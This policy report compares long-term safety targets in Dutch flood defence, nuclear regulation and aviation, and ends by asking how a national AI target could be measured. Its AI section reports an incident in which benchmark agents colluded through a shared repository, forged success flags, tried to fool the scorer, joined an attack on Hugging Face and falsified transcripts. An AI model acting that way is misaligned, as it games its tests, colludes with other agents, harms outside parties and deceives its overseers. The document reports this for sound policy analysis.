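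Each year, a group of experts, including people from the weather service and the statistics office, tells the commissioner about new findings. The commissioner draws up a progress report and proposals with the regional authorities and sends them to the minister in the summer. On the third Tuesday of September, when the government presents the national budget, the minister sends parliament the plan and the Delta Fund's budget. The cabinet must state how it has taken the commissioner's advice into account, so MPs can compare what the commissioner thinks is necessary with what the cabinet wants to spend. The whole strategy is also reviewed every six years, according to the Delta Programme.

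The government sets the fund's budget 14 years ahead. A water authority may start designing a dike in 2026 and not build it until 2033, so it needs some assurance that the money will be there. The 21 water authorities levy their own taxes and together pay half the cost of strengthening the dikes, so they lose out directly if the government doesn't pay its half.

### From one person's risk to one stretch of dike

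Since 2017 the law has set standards for the primary flood defences, which are the dikes, dunes, dams and barriers that hold back the sea, the major rivers and the large lakes. The standards are based on a limit on individual risk. The Delta Programme aims to ensure that by 2050 at the latest, nobody behind these defences has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood.

That limit is on a person's risk of dying, so an engineer has to convert it into a failure probability for the dike by estimating what share of residents would leave in time and what share of the rest would die. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the residents behind a river dike would leave before a breach, because high water on a river gives days of warning, and that 1% of those who stayed would die. A resident's chance of dying if the dike fails is then 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. To keep the yearly risk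 at 0.00001, the dike's yearly probability of failure can be at most 0.00001 / 0.004 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400.

A village on the coast would get less warning, and the water would be deeper and rise faster. If only 10% left in time and 5% of the others died, the chance of dying in a breach would be 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The highest allowed probability of the dike failing would then be about 1 in 4,500 a year. To give residents of both places the same protection, the coastal dike would have to be about 11 times less likely to fail.

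The standard is stricter where a flood would do exceptional damage. If a breach at the river town would cost €20 billion, a dike that fails once in 400 years causes an average loss of €50 million a year. A €500 million rebuild that made the dike ten times safer would save €45 million a year and pay for itself in about 11 years, even though the limit on individual risk does not require the rebuild.

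This target is a probability, like the limits US regulators set for nuclear reactors, so the country can miss it without a single death. Inspectors can find and report a weak dike in a dry year. But the distance to the target depends on estimates, which can change a lot. In 2023 the managers of the defences raised their estimate of the work needed, and the programme put the total at up to 2,000 km of dike. By 2025 the estimate had fallen to 1,590 km.

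### Behind on the dikes

The first national assessment of the defences, which ended in 2022, found that most of them did not meet the standards. By the programme's latest count, the water authorities and the national water agency had strengthened or declared safe 219 km of dike since 2014, or roughly 20 km a year. Finishing the remaining 1,400 km or so by 2050 would take an average of 56 km a year. The plan for 2025 to 2036 covers 887 km, or about 74 km a year.

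About 80% of the 9 million people behind primary defences already had the basic level of protection in 2020, even though most defences fall short of their standards. This is possible because a dike in front of a city can keep each resident's risk below the limit and still fail the stricter standard that applies there. The programme expects the share of people with basic protection to reach only 82% by 2029, which would leave the other 18% to be protected in the following 21 years.

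Money is also short. In the Deltaprogramma for 2026, the Dutch edition of the yearly plan, the commissioner, Co Verdaas, estimated that the measures from 2015 to 2050 would cost €38 billion, give or take €4 billion, and that about €29 billion would be available. The €9 billion gap was down from €13 billion the year before, mainly because of the shorter estimate for the dikes. But the estimates for 16 projects close to construction had risen by about €415 million in a year, as much as the dike programme spends annually.

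On 7 September 2026 Verdaas went further and told the government that the country must at least double its spending on water. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) puts the present total at just over €11 billion a year, about 1% of GDP. That includes spending by all public bodies, including on fresh water and protection against cloudbursts. The Delta Fund provides only about a sixth of it. In a statement published that day, Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026), the commissioner said that carrying on as before is not an option. He wants preparations to start on a successor to the storm surge barrier near Rotterdam, and he says farmers in some places will have to accept salty soil.

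It is unusual for a government-appointed official to say this in public, eight days before a budget. The statement did not oblige the cabinet to find the money, though. The Deltaprogramma (2026) for 2027 keeps the 2050 goal for flood protection and calls for more intensive work towards it.

### How governments have taken money from the fund

The programme has survived several changes of government. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, the responsible ministry, published the fund's 2025 budget under Barry Madlener of the PVV, a radical-right party that had campaigned against climate policy. Robert Tieman of the BBB, a farmers' party, presented the next budget, and Vincent Karremans of the VVD presented the one after that. All three kept the fund and the commissioner. This is a limited test, because the VVD has sat in every cabinet since the Delta Act took effect. Nobody yet knows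 how the programme would fare under a government made up entirely of parties new to office.

The law protects the fund's existence much better than its size. Veerman's committee wanted to pay for it with loans and part of the country's natural gas revenue. Instead, parliament sets the amount each year in an ordinary budget act, most recently in Staatsblad's *Wet van 8 april 2026 tot vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat* (2026).

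In spring 2025 the government took €387 million out of the fund for the years up to 2038. According to the minister's written answers to MPs, in Tweede Kamer's *Verslag houdende een lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2025), €17 million of this came from a surplus and helped compensate parents whom the tax office had wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud. For the rest, the government withheld part of the fund's usual compensation for rising prices, and it used some of that money to reverse cuts to education.

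The €387 million is only about 1.4% of what the fund expects to spend over 14 years. The method matters more than the amount, because few people notice when a budget fails to keep up with prices. The fund spends about €1.9 billion a year. If prices rise by 4% and the government compensates for only 3%, the fund can buy about €19 million less work each year, or about €270 million over 14 years, without the budget showing a single cancelled dike. The minister conceded that the programme might reach some of its goals later as a result.

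The same budget reserved an extra €1 billion for dikes. The water authorities had offered €1.25 billion and asked the state to match it. Verdaas welcomed the reservation as a sign of urgency but pointed out that he had already counted the money as available to the programme, so the overall gap stayed the same. Without a commissioner, the public would probably have heard only about the extra billion.

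Governments have also moved money between years. The 2025 budget postponed €255 million from 2026, and the minister said no project would suffer. The fund then overspent in 2025. Tweede Kamer papers from spring 2026 list the overspending, the earlier deferrals and the withheld compensation for price rises among the reasons the fund's cash no longer matched its planned work. The ministry brought €225 million forward from 2027 to close the gap. In further Tweede Kamer questions, MPs then asked how €260 million less for flood safety in 2027 fitted with plans to speed up work on the dikes.

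These examples come from 2025 and 2026, so they don't show how earlier cabinets treated the fund. They do show that a fund set up by law can shrink while everybody supports its purpose. Provinces and water authorities have a reason to defend the fund, because their own plans depend on the money. The province of South Holland, for example, has asked parliament to close a gap that it puts at €12 billion, according to Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro*.

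### Two offices for future generations

Israel and Hungary each created an office to represent people who aren't born yet. Neither office lasted long in its original form, although both were formally more independent of ministers than the Delta commissioner is.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up its Commission for Future Generations in 2001. A parliamentary committee chose the commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, and the Speaker appointed him. According to the World Future Council (2016), the commission could initiate bills. It could also comment on other bills, and its right to enough time to prepare an opinion let it delay them in practice. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* cites the view that this amounted to an informal veto. Shoham wrote that using this power risked "drawing antagonism from all sides", and that he used it rarely and only behind the scenes.

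Israel closed the commission after its first term ended in 2006. Shoham's main power had been to obstruct Knesset members, who could abolish his job. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) gives two reasons for the closure, taken from a review by the Knesset's researchers. Members objected to the cost, and they felt the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that an outside body was deciding what was morally good and bad.

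Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as the first ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He had his own office, alongside three other ombudsmen. From January 2012, a new constitution merged his office into the office of a single commissioner for fundamental rights, and Fülöp became a deputy. The research project Converge reports that his staff fell to four. He submitted his resignation that August, and AJBH's *The Role of the Ombudsman*, a page from the merged office, links his departure to the changes.

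The Hungarian post still exists, but it has lost most of its machinery. Parliament elected a successor within weeks, and in 2017 it elected another by 178 votes to 5, as Daily News Hungary's *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman* reports. The holder needs the votes of two-thirds of all MPs, but this offered little protection because the governing parties held more than two-thirds of the seats when they wrote the new constitution. Unlike the Israelis, they were reorganising every ombudsman, and the future generations office had done little to make itself hard to merge.

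| | Delta commissioner | Israel's commission | Hungary's ombudsman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the holder | The government | A parliamentary committee | Two-thirds of parliament |
| Main task | Proposing a yearly plan | Commenting on bills | Investigating complaints |
| Goal with a number | Yes, for floods | No | No |
| Money for measures | The Delta Fund | None | None |
| Outcome | In place since 2012 | Closed after one term | Reduced to a deputy in 2012 |

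Neither office had a number by which outsiders could judge it. Converge's account of the Hungarian office mentions counts of complaints, legal proceedings and events, which measure how busy the staff were. Neither office paid for anything that other people would miss, so no town lost something like a dike when Israel closed the commission. The Delta commissioner also gets the water authorities, provinces and ministries to agree on a list of projects, which ministers would otherwise have to do themselves.

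None of this proves that an office needs a fund to last. Wales appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2016, and that office has lasted longer than Israel's did, without a fund, though Labour led every Welsh government during the office's first ten years. The Dutch also had an advantage that no law could supply, because nearly 60% of their country could flood and voters can easily see whom the spending protects.

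Within the Dutch programme, flood safety and fresh water share the Delta Fund and the commissioner, but their targets and budgets differ. Flood safety has a numerical standard in law, and the 2026 budget sets aside at least €450 million a year for it until 2039. For fresh water the programme aims only to make the country resilient to shortages by 2050, and that budget line falls from €58 million in 2026 to €3 million in 2029 and then to nothing. The fund holds a separate reserve for fresh water, but the government drew on it and other reserves in 2025 to find the €17 million for the wronged parents. The next coalition seems to have the same priorities. According to Westerwolde Actueel's *Reactie provincie Groningen op de Miljoenennota 2027* (2026), the province of Groningen found that the 2027 budget gave flood safety great weight but offered less long-term money for fresh water and climate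 adaptation.

The legal standard may therefore protect the money better than the fund or the commissioner does. But floods kill people suddenly, while droughts in the Netherlands mostly ruin crops, so governments might favour dikes even without a legal standard. The plan for 2027 also proposes targets for the availability of fresh water. If the government adopts them and the freshwater budget line recovers, that would be some evidence that the standard protects funding.

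## How can a goal be set for accidents that almost never happen?

The Dutch can check their flood target by inspecting dikes, without waiting for a flood. Nuclear regulators need a similar check because they can learn almost nothing about reactor safety by counting deaths. In the United States, only one large commercial reactor has melted part of its core, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, and investigators linked no deaths to it. The country would still have met a target of zero reactor deaths that year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, therefore set its 1986 goals as limits on the probability of harm.

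### From Three Mile Island to 1986

Before the Three Mile Island accident, regulators judged a reactor safe if it complied with their engineering rules, and they did not say how much risk remained. They had no method for calculating that risk until a federal team published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended numerical goals seven weeks after the accident. The committee is a panel of experts that reviews the NRC's work. The president's commission on the accident also urged the NRC to explain its safety philosophy more clearly.

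The advisers proposed a trial version in October 1980. It covered how often fuel could melt, the risk to a plant's neighbours and the number of deaths expected across society. For each, it set a limit that the NRC should not let plants exceed and a lower goal to aim for. The advisers estimated that pollution from coal plants caused 10 to 200 cancer deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, so for the same amount of nuclear power they set the limit at 10 and the goal at under 2. They also gave extra weight to disasters by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, which makes an accident that kills 1,000 people count as about 4,000 deaths. Plants that met the limits would still have to make any improvement that cost less than $1 million per cancer death averted, or $5 million per early death.

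The NRC simplified this into a draft in 1982, revised it in 1983, and tried out the revised version for two years. During the trial, staff could not use the goals to license plants, and nobody could argue about them in the agency's hearings. Staff reran a few past decisions to see whether the goals would have changed them. The decisions mostly agreed with the goals, but the results depended on how staff applied the goals and handled uncertainty.

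One change after the trial made the goals stricter. The 1983 version averaged cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant, and the final version used 10 miles. If people were spread evenly, only 4% of those within 50 miles would live within 10. In a 50-mile average, the tiny risk to people farther away could have offset a high risk to those near the plant.

In August 1986 the commissioners adopted two qualitative goals. The first is that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants. The second is that the risk to society as a whole from nuclear plants should be comparable to or lower than the risk from other practical ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

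### One thousandth of ordinary risk

Two health objectives define "significant". A plant should add at most 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, and at most 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. The NRC usually assumes that about 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 die of cancer, so the limits are about 5 in 10 million a year for accidents and 2 in 1 million a year for cancer.

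| | Death soon after a reactor accident | Death from cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose risk | The average person within 1 mile of the site | People within 10 miles |
| Yearly risk from other causes | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Most that the plant should add | 5 in 10 million | 2 in 1 million |
| Engineering limit that stands in for it | One large early release of radiation per 100,000 reactor-years | One severe core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years |

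The commissioners chose 0.1% because they thought it low enough that people could live beside a plant without special concern. They added that a somewhat larger risk would not necessarily be significant, so the figure is a judgement about how much risk neighbours should have to accept. The risk it allows also depends on how many people die in other accidents. By 2023 the US rate of accidental death had risen to about 6.6 in 10,000, largely because of drug overdoses. If the NRC recalculated the objective with that rate, reactors could become about a third more dangerous and still comply.

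Counting deaths could not show whether a plant meets the cancer objective. Among 100,000 people living within 10 miles of a plant, about 200 die of cancer each year, and chance moves that number up or down by about 14. The objective allows the plant to add 0.2 deaths a year. Stein's (2022) *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation*, written for the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, argued that this makes the objectives unsuitable for a rule that judges plants by results. The objection is sound if the results are deaths, but weaker if regulators can measure something nearer to the reactor.

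### What the engineering limits allow

The risk to a neighbour depends on the wind, the time of day and how quickly people leave. A reactor designer controls none of these, so engineers use limits on the plant itself. In 1990 the commissioners called a yearly core damage probability below 1 in 10,000 "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". For new designs they also accepted an objective that the containment, the building meant to hold in the radiation, should fail in no more than one core damage accident in ten. Multiplying the two limits gives at most one containment failure per 100,000 reactor-years.

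The conversion reverses the one the Dutch use for dikes. If a large early release happens once in 100,000 reactor-years, the plant meets the objective for early deaths as long as the release has at most a 5% chance of killing the average person within a mile (0.00001 × 0.05 = 5 in 10 million). For cancer, a core damage accident can add up to 2 percentage points to a neighbour's lifetime risk without breaching the objective. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, says the limits leave some margin below the health objectives.

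The benchmark is easier to judge for a whole country. If 90 reactors each just met it, the United States could expect 0.009 core damage events a year, or one every 111 years. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one would be about 30%. If the reactors also just met the stricter limit on radiation releases, the chance of at least one such release over the same period would be about 3.5%. Many people who would accept a risk of "1 in 10,000" per reactor per year might be unhappy with 30%, although the two figures describe the same level of safety.

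A limit per reactor also doesn't limit the number of reactors. President Donald Trump's 2025 order on nuclear regulation aims to raise US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. With four times as many reactors of today's size, all just meeting the benchmark, the expected time between core damage events would fall from 111 years to 28. Smaller reactors would each contain less radioactive material, but the country would need more of them.

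Operating experience can't settle whether the fleet meets the benchmark. If the true rate were one event per 2,000 reactor-years, five times the benchmark, 90 reactors would still have a 41% chance of running for 20 years without one. At the benchmark rate, the chance would be 84%. Twenty years without an event is therefore only weak evidence that the fleet meets the benchmark.

### Calculating accidents that nobody has seen

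Probabilistic risk assessment, the method that came out of the 1975 study, breaks a rare accident into steps that happen often enough to count. Suppose a plant loses its connection to the power grid once every 20 years. It has two backup diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If neither starts, the crew has a few hours to restore power and fails one time in ten. The yearly chance of core damage by this route is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 500,000. Analysts repeat this for every other route they can think of, such as broken pipes, fires and earthquakes, and add up the results.

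The weak point is the assumption that the generators fail independently. Suppose each still fails one time in 50, but one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as bad fuel or a flooded basement. The chance of core damage rises to about 1 in 86,000, nearly six times as high, even though neither generator has become less reliable. In 2011, a tsunami knocked out nearly all the diesel generators at Japan's Fukushima plant at once.

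The advisers who had proposed the goals were among the first to warn against taking such numbers literally. In 1987 they wrote of "a fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". Data on equipment vary and may not apply to the plant in question, some of the physics is poorly understood, and an analysis always leaves something out. The methods of the time were also much better at assessing a plant's design than how its crew ran it. This gap mattered because operators at Three Mile Island had misread the situation and turned down the emergency cooling.

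The NRC excluded sabotage from its goals because it saw no basis for measuring its probability. A risk tolerance for deliberate misuse of AI would run into the same problem.

The advisers still supported numerical goals because they thought staff and industry would make more consistent decisions with them, provided that regulators kept generous safety margins in the rules. Risk assessment is most useful for comparisons. In the example, a third generator in a separate building is clearly worth more than a better fuel filter for the other two, even if every figure is wrong by half. But the method is not precise enough to distinguish a plant total of 1 in 9,000 from one of 1 in 11,000. For this reason, the commissioners decided in 1990 not to make the numerical objectives licensing standards.

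### Why a statement without legal force lasted

The goals have lasted 40 years, partly because they cost plant owners little. By 1990 the NRC had reviewed risk assessments for a sample of plants and found that these plants did better than the health objectives, so their owners had nothing to fix.

The goals also protected the industry from its regulator. Once a plant is running, the NRC can order improvements beyond the legal minimum only if they bring a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. Staff use the core damage benchmark to screen such proposals, and in 1990 the commissioners told them to treat the goals as guidance on "how far to go". A company can therefore cite the goals to resist an order for an expensive new pump, which gives the industry a reason to defend the goals.

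*Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000), by the NRC's most senior staff official, describes a public workshop at which hardly anyone wanted to revise the 1986 safety goals. A representative of Public Citizen, a consumer group, suspected that the agency would use new goals to relax its rules. Industry representatives objected to making the core damage benchmark a main goal, since it is stricter than the health objectives for most plants. The commissioners approved modest updates but refused to make preventing core damage even a qualitative goal. The draft in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) kept most of the 1986 text, including the commissioners' line that they were discussing "acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths".

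In 2023 the NRC's staff tried to give the health objectives legal force for advanced reactors. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) recounts that the commissioners rejected this and had each applicant propose its own measure of risk. White's employer, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, had lobbied against the requirement, arguing that it would force every company to use the same kind of analysis. So the goals have survived partly because they never became legally binding. They still had effects through other rules that used their numbers.

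### A binding rule in trouble

The history of a related principle supports this reading. For more than 50 years, NRC rules have required anyone who uses radioactive material to keep people's exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA applies alongside fixed limits of 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public (a rem is a unit of radiation dose). A company that keeps its workers at 4 rem meets the limit but violates ALARA if it could easily get them down to 1.

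In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the scientific model behind it. Under this model, known as linear no-threshold, every extra dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the agency upheld the model and concluded that the evidence did not support declaring any dose completely safe. But on 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its rules. It said that its dose limits would stay the same and that it was removing "unnecessary ambiguity" (NRC, 2026).

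The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, explained the objection in an interview for Federal News Network's *NRC seeks ‘clarity’ in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (2026). He described a road with a 55 mph limit and a second rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, and said drivers, police and courts would all read the second rule differently. His comparison is weakened somewhat by the fact that many US states require drivers to go no faster than is reasonable for the conditions, whatever the sign says. But some radiation specialists share his complaint. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that ALARA was a fair idea but in practice forced companies into ever stricter measures.

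Critics think ALARA provides protection that the dose limits can't. A common estimate under the linear model is that 1 rem adds about 5 in 10,000 to a person's chance of dying of cancer. Someone who received the full public limit of 0.1 rem every year would then face an added risk of 5 in 100,000 a year, which is 25 times what the 1986 cancer objective allows a plant to add for the average neighbour. Actual doses to neighbours are far lower, and ALARA is one of the reasons. In the 1986 goals, the commissioners treated routine releases as too small to analyse plant by plant because owners complied with existing radiation rules, which include design guides based on ALARA.

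Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, fears that companies will lose their incentive to protect people more than the limits require. The industry replies, in WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026), that work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive, so doses will stay low anyway. That argument is plausible for workers, whose exposure costs their employer money, but weaker for people who live nearby. The claim that the limits are unchanged also needs qualifying, because the NRC would let workers exceed some annual limits if their doses stayed within a multi-year total, and would allow case-by-case exceptions to the public limit.

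The expected savings are small. The agency estimates them at $9.5 million a year for everyone it regulates, including hospitals. If all of this went to power reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year. Nieh expects little change at existing plants and says the gain will come from designing new, smaller reactors faster. The estimate may not capture that gain.

According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, the NRC argues that inspectors and companies read ALARA as a duty to keep cutting doses "without a reasonable stopping point". The NRC could have addressed this without dropping the principle by setting a maximum price per death averted, as its advisers proposed in 1980. It tried out a similar figure in 1983.

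The rule could take effect early in 2027. Comparing ALARA with the safety goals is a little unfair, because Trump's order named ALARA and not the goals. But it probably did so because licensees had to follow ALARA every day and disliked the cost, while the goals placed no direct requirements on them. The NRC's formal independence from the White House gave ALARA limited protection. Trump dismissed one of the agency's commissioners in June 2025. Thirteen months after the order, the agency kept the science he had criticised but gave up ALARA, the duty based on it.

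Trump's order also affected the advisers who first proposed the goals. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that a rule published in November would largely limit the committee to reviews required by statute. The committee would lose its power to recommend a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. It would leave the safety goals' wording and numbers unchanged but weaken part of the process that produced them.

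### Learning from near misses

When accidents are too rare to learn from, regulators can study precursors, events that did no serious harm but could have. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Nobody was hurt. The NRC later used risk assessment to estimate that the plant had run a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage, the same risk a reactor at the benchmark would accumulate in 60 years.

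US airlines have built their safety programme around precursors. Two crashes in 1996, of a ValuJet plane in Florida and TWA Flight 800 off New York, killed 340 people. President Bill Clinton set up a commission under his vice-president, Al Gore, which in February 1997 recommended cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80% within ten years, from about five per 10 million flights to one. With roughly 10 million airline flights a year in the country, officials would have only about one fatal accident a year from which to judge the programme if it succeeded.

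The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pursue the goal. The team sorted past crashes by type, such as flying into the ground or losing control, estimated how many deaths each possible remedy would prevent, and chose the most promising ones. Companies adopted most of these voluntarily. One was a cockpit system that compares the plane's position with a map of the terrain and warns the pilots of a mountain ahead. By the team's count, the risk of dying on a US airline flight fell by 83% over about a decade. Newer aircraft and new regulations also contributed, and no one knows how much of the decline would have happened without the goal.

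Counting precursors can show progress sooner than counting accidents. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 3% of 10 million landings a year are "unstable", meaning that the plane comes in too fast or too high, and that one unstable landing in 100,000 ends in a crash. That makes 300,000 unstable landings and three crashes a year. If better training cuts the share to 2%, airlines will see 100,000 fewer unstable landings within a year, but it would take many years to tell whether a fall from three crashes to two was just luck.

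To get such data, people have to report their own mistakes. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected confidential reports of near misses. Many airlines also record every flight's speed, height and angle, and in 2007 the FAA began pooling these records with pilots' reports after removing names. The FAA promises in most cases not to use them for enforcement. This addresses the problem of the bricklayer's broken finger, because pilots can usually report an error without being punished.

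The goal stayed in place when George W. Bush succeeded Clinton, and the team then set another, to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. Airlines had good reason to cooperate, since a crash at one airline scares passengers away from the others too. Most of the early remedies had no cost that the public would notice.

Precursor data help only if somebody acts on them. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found 15,214 occasions in FAA records between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had these records before the collision,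 and it closed the nearby stretch of the helicopter route six weeks after it.

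## What could a national target for advanced AI measure?

A national target could measure the harm from advanced AI, the chance of that harm, or near misses. Advanced AI now produces near misses, as aviation does.

A country setting a target for 2035 could promise that no AI system will cause a serious harm (a zero-harm target), or that the chance of an AI catastrophe will stay below 1% a year (a probability ceiling). It could also promise that an independent body will test every advanced model before release (a coverage target). The zero-harm target is the easiest to explain to voters, but it is hard to define which harms count as serious.

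### Zero serious harms

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of the legal definitions. On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a known software flaw to turn into a working attack. The agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible because their flaws could not be exploited.

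The nonprofit evaluator METR later sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software through the same internal repository, and one found that it could leave messages there for others. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

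Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool it. On 11 July about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have submitted their forged flags and passed.

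Three laws set thresholds that a zero-harm target could borrow:

| | Serious or catastrophic harm | Lesser events to report | The Hugging Face break-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (2024) | A "serious incident" starts at one death or serious harm to one person's health. It also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment | A code of practice for developers adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Probably reportable under the code, less clearly a serious incident under the Act |
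| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Not a catastrophe, arguably reportable |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Includes autonomous behaviour nobody asked for, or a critical failure of controls, if it is evidence of increased risk | Not a critical harm, probably a reportable safety incident |

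Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 in return for amendments that move it close to SB 53, though it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act takes effect in January 2027. California's thresholds are also being used outside the law. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) interviews the computer scientist Stephen Casper, whose group used a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, to define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack.

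The break-in was the type of event that California's SB 53 describes as a catastrophe, because the law lists both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But it was far too small to qualify, since it injured nobody and Hugging Face is unlikely to have lost anything close to a billion dollars.

Whether California's SB 53 required OpenAI to report the incident depends on the law's clause about deception. The agents researched ways to edit or delete their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it checked. SB 53 exempts deception during a test designed to elicit deception, but ExploitGym tests hacking, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. Lawyers could still argue for a long time about the word "materially".

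So 700 agents can attack another company without breaching a target of zero catastrophes on the American definitions. The European definition has the opposite problem, because it counts a single death to which an AI system led "directly or indirectly", and families have already sued developers over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. If courts or inspectors accept even one of those claims, a country that adopted the EU threshold would miss its target in the first year and probably in most years after. The target could survive this, since Sweden has kept its goal of zero road deaths despite missing it every year since 1997. But the cause of a suicide is less obvious than the cause of a road death, so the annual argument would be about which deaths to count.

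With the higher threshold, a country could report success every year and learn very little from it. If the chance of a catastrophe is p each year, independent of other years, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest annual chance that is still reasonably plausible after n years without a catastrophe. After ten such years, it is about 26%. A country that has a catastrophe every four years on average would still have about a 5% chance of getting through a decade without one.

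After four years, roughly the time since ChatGPT appeared, the bound is 53%. Getting it below 1% would take nearly 300 years. Few people think the real figure is anywhere near these bounds, but they base that view on other evidence, to which the clean record adds little. The formula also overstates what the record shows, because it assumes that p stays constant. If models gain dangerous abilities every few months, a 2024 without incident is even weaker evidence about the risk in 2027.

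A government can also protect a record of zero by how it counts incidents. California's threshold applies to a single incident, so three related attacks that each kill 40 people could all go uncounted. The developer must also have "materially" contributed, and a ministry that wants to report zero can always dispute that. The simplest method is to investigate less. METR's team wrote that, while drafting their report and negotiating redactions, they knew it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They stood by their conclusions, but officials keeping a national count would face the same pressure every year, as the supervisor did with the bricklayer's broken finger.

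### A ceiling on the chance of catastrophe

A risk tolerance is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. Under US aviation rules, for example, a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers extra safeguards, whatever the estimated probability of harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observed that AI companies had begun to adopt capability thresholds but did not appear to have any risk tolerances. They thought risk tolerances were better in principle but too hard to evaluate in practice. They advised setting a risk tolerance, using it to set capability thresholds, and then making decisions mainly by those thresholds.

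An example with invented numbers shows how a national target could become a requirement for developers. The house-fire country allots a tenth of its 1% ceiling to biological weapons, so AI may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people. Suppose 200 people a year would like to carry out such an attack. Without AI, each has a one in a million chance of succeeding that year. With the full help of a model that can guide a novice through the laboratory work, each has a ten in a million chance. The model then adds 200 × 0.000009, or 0.0018, to the yearly chance of an attack, which is over the limit of 0.001. That level of ability becomes the capability threshold, and any developer whose model reaches it must have safeguards that remove at least 44% of the added risk.

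Testers can find out whether a model guides a novice through laboratory work, but nobody knows whether there are 20, 200 or 2,000 would-be attackers. If there are 20, the model needs no safeguards, and if there are 2,000, the safeguards must stop 94% of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage out of its safety goals for much the same reason.

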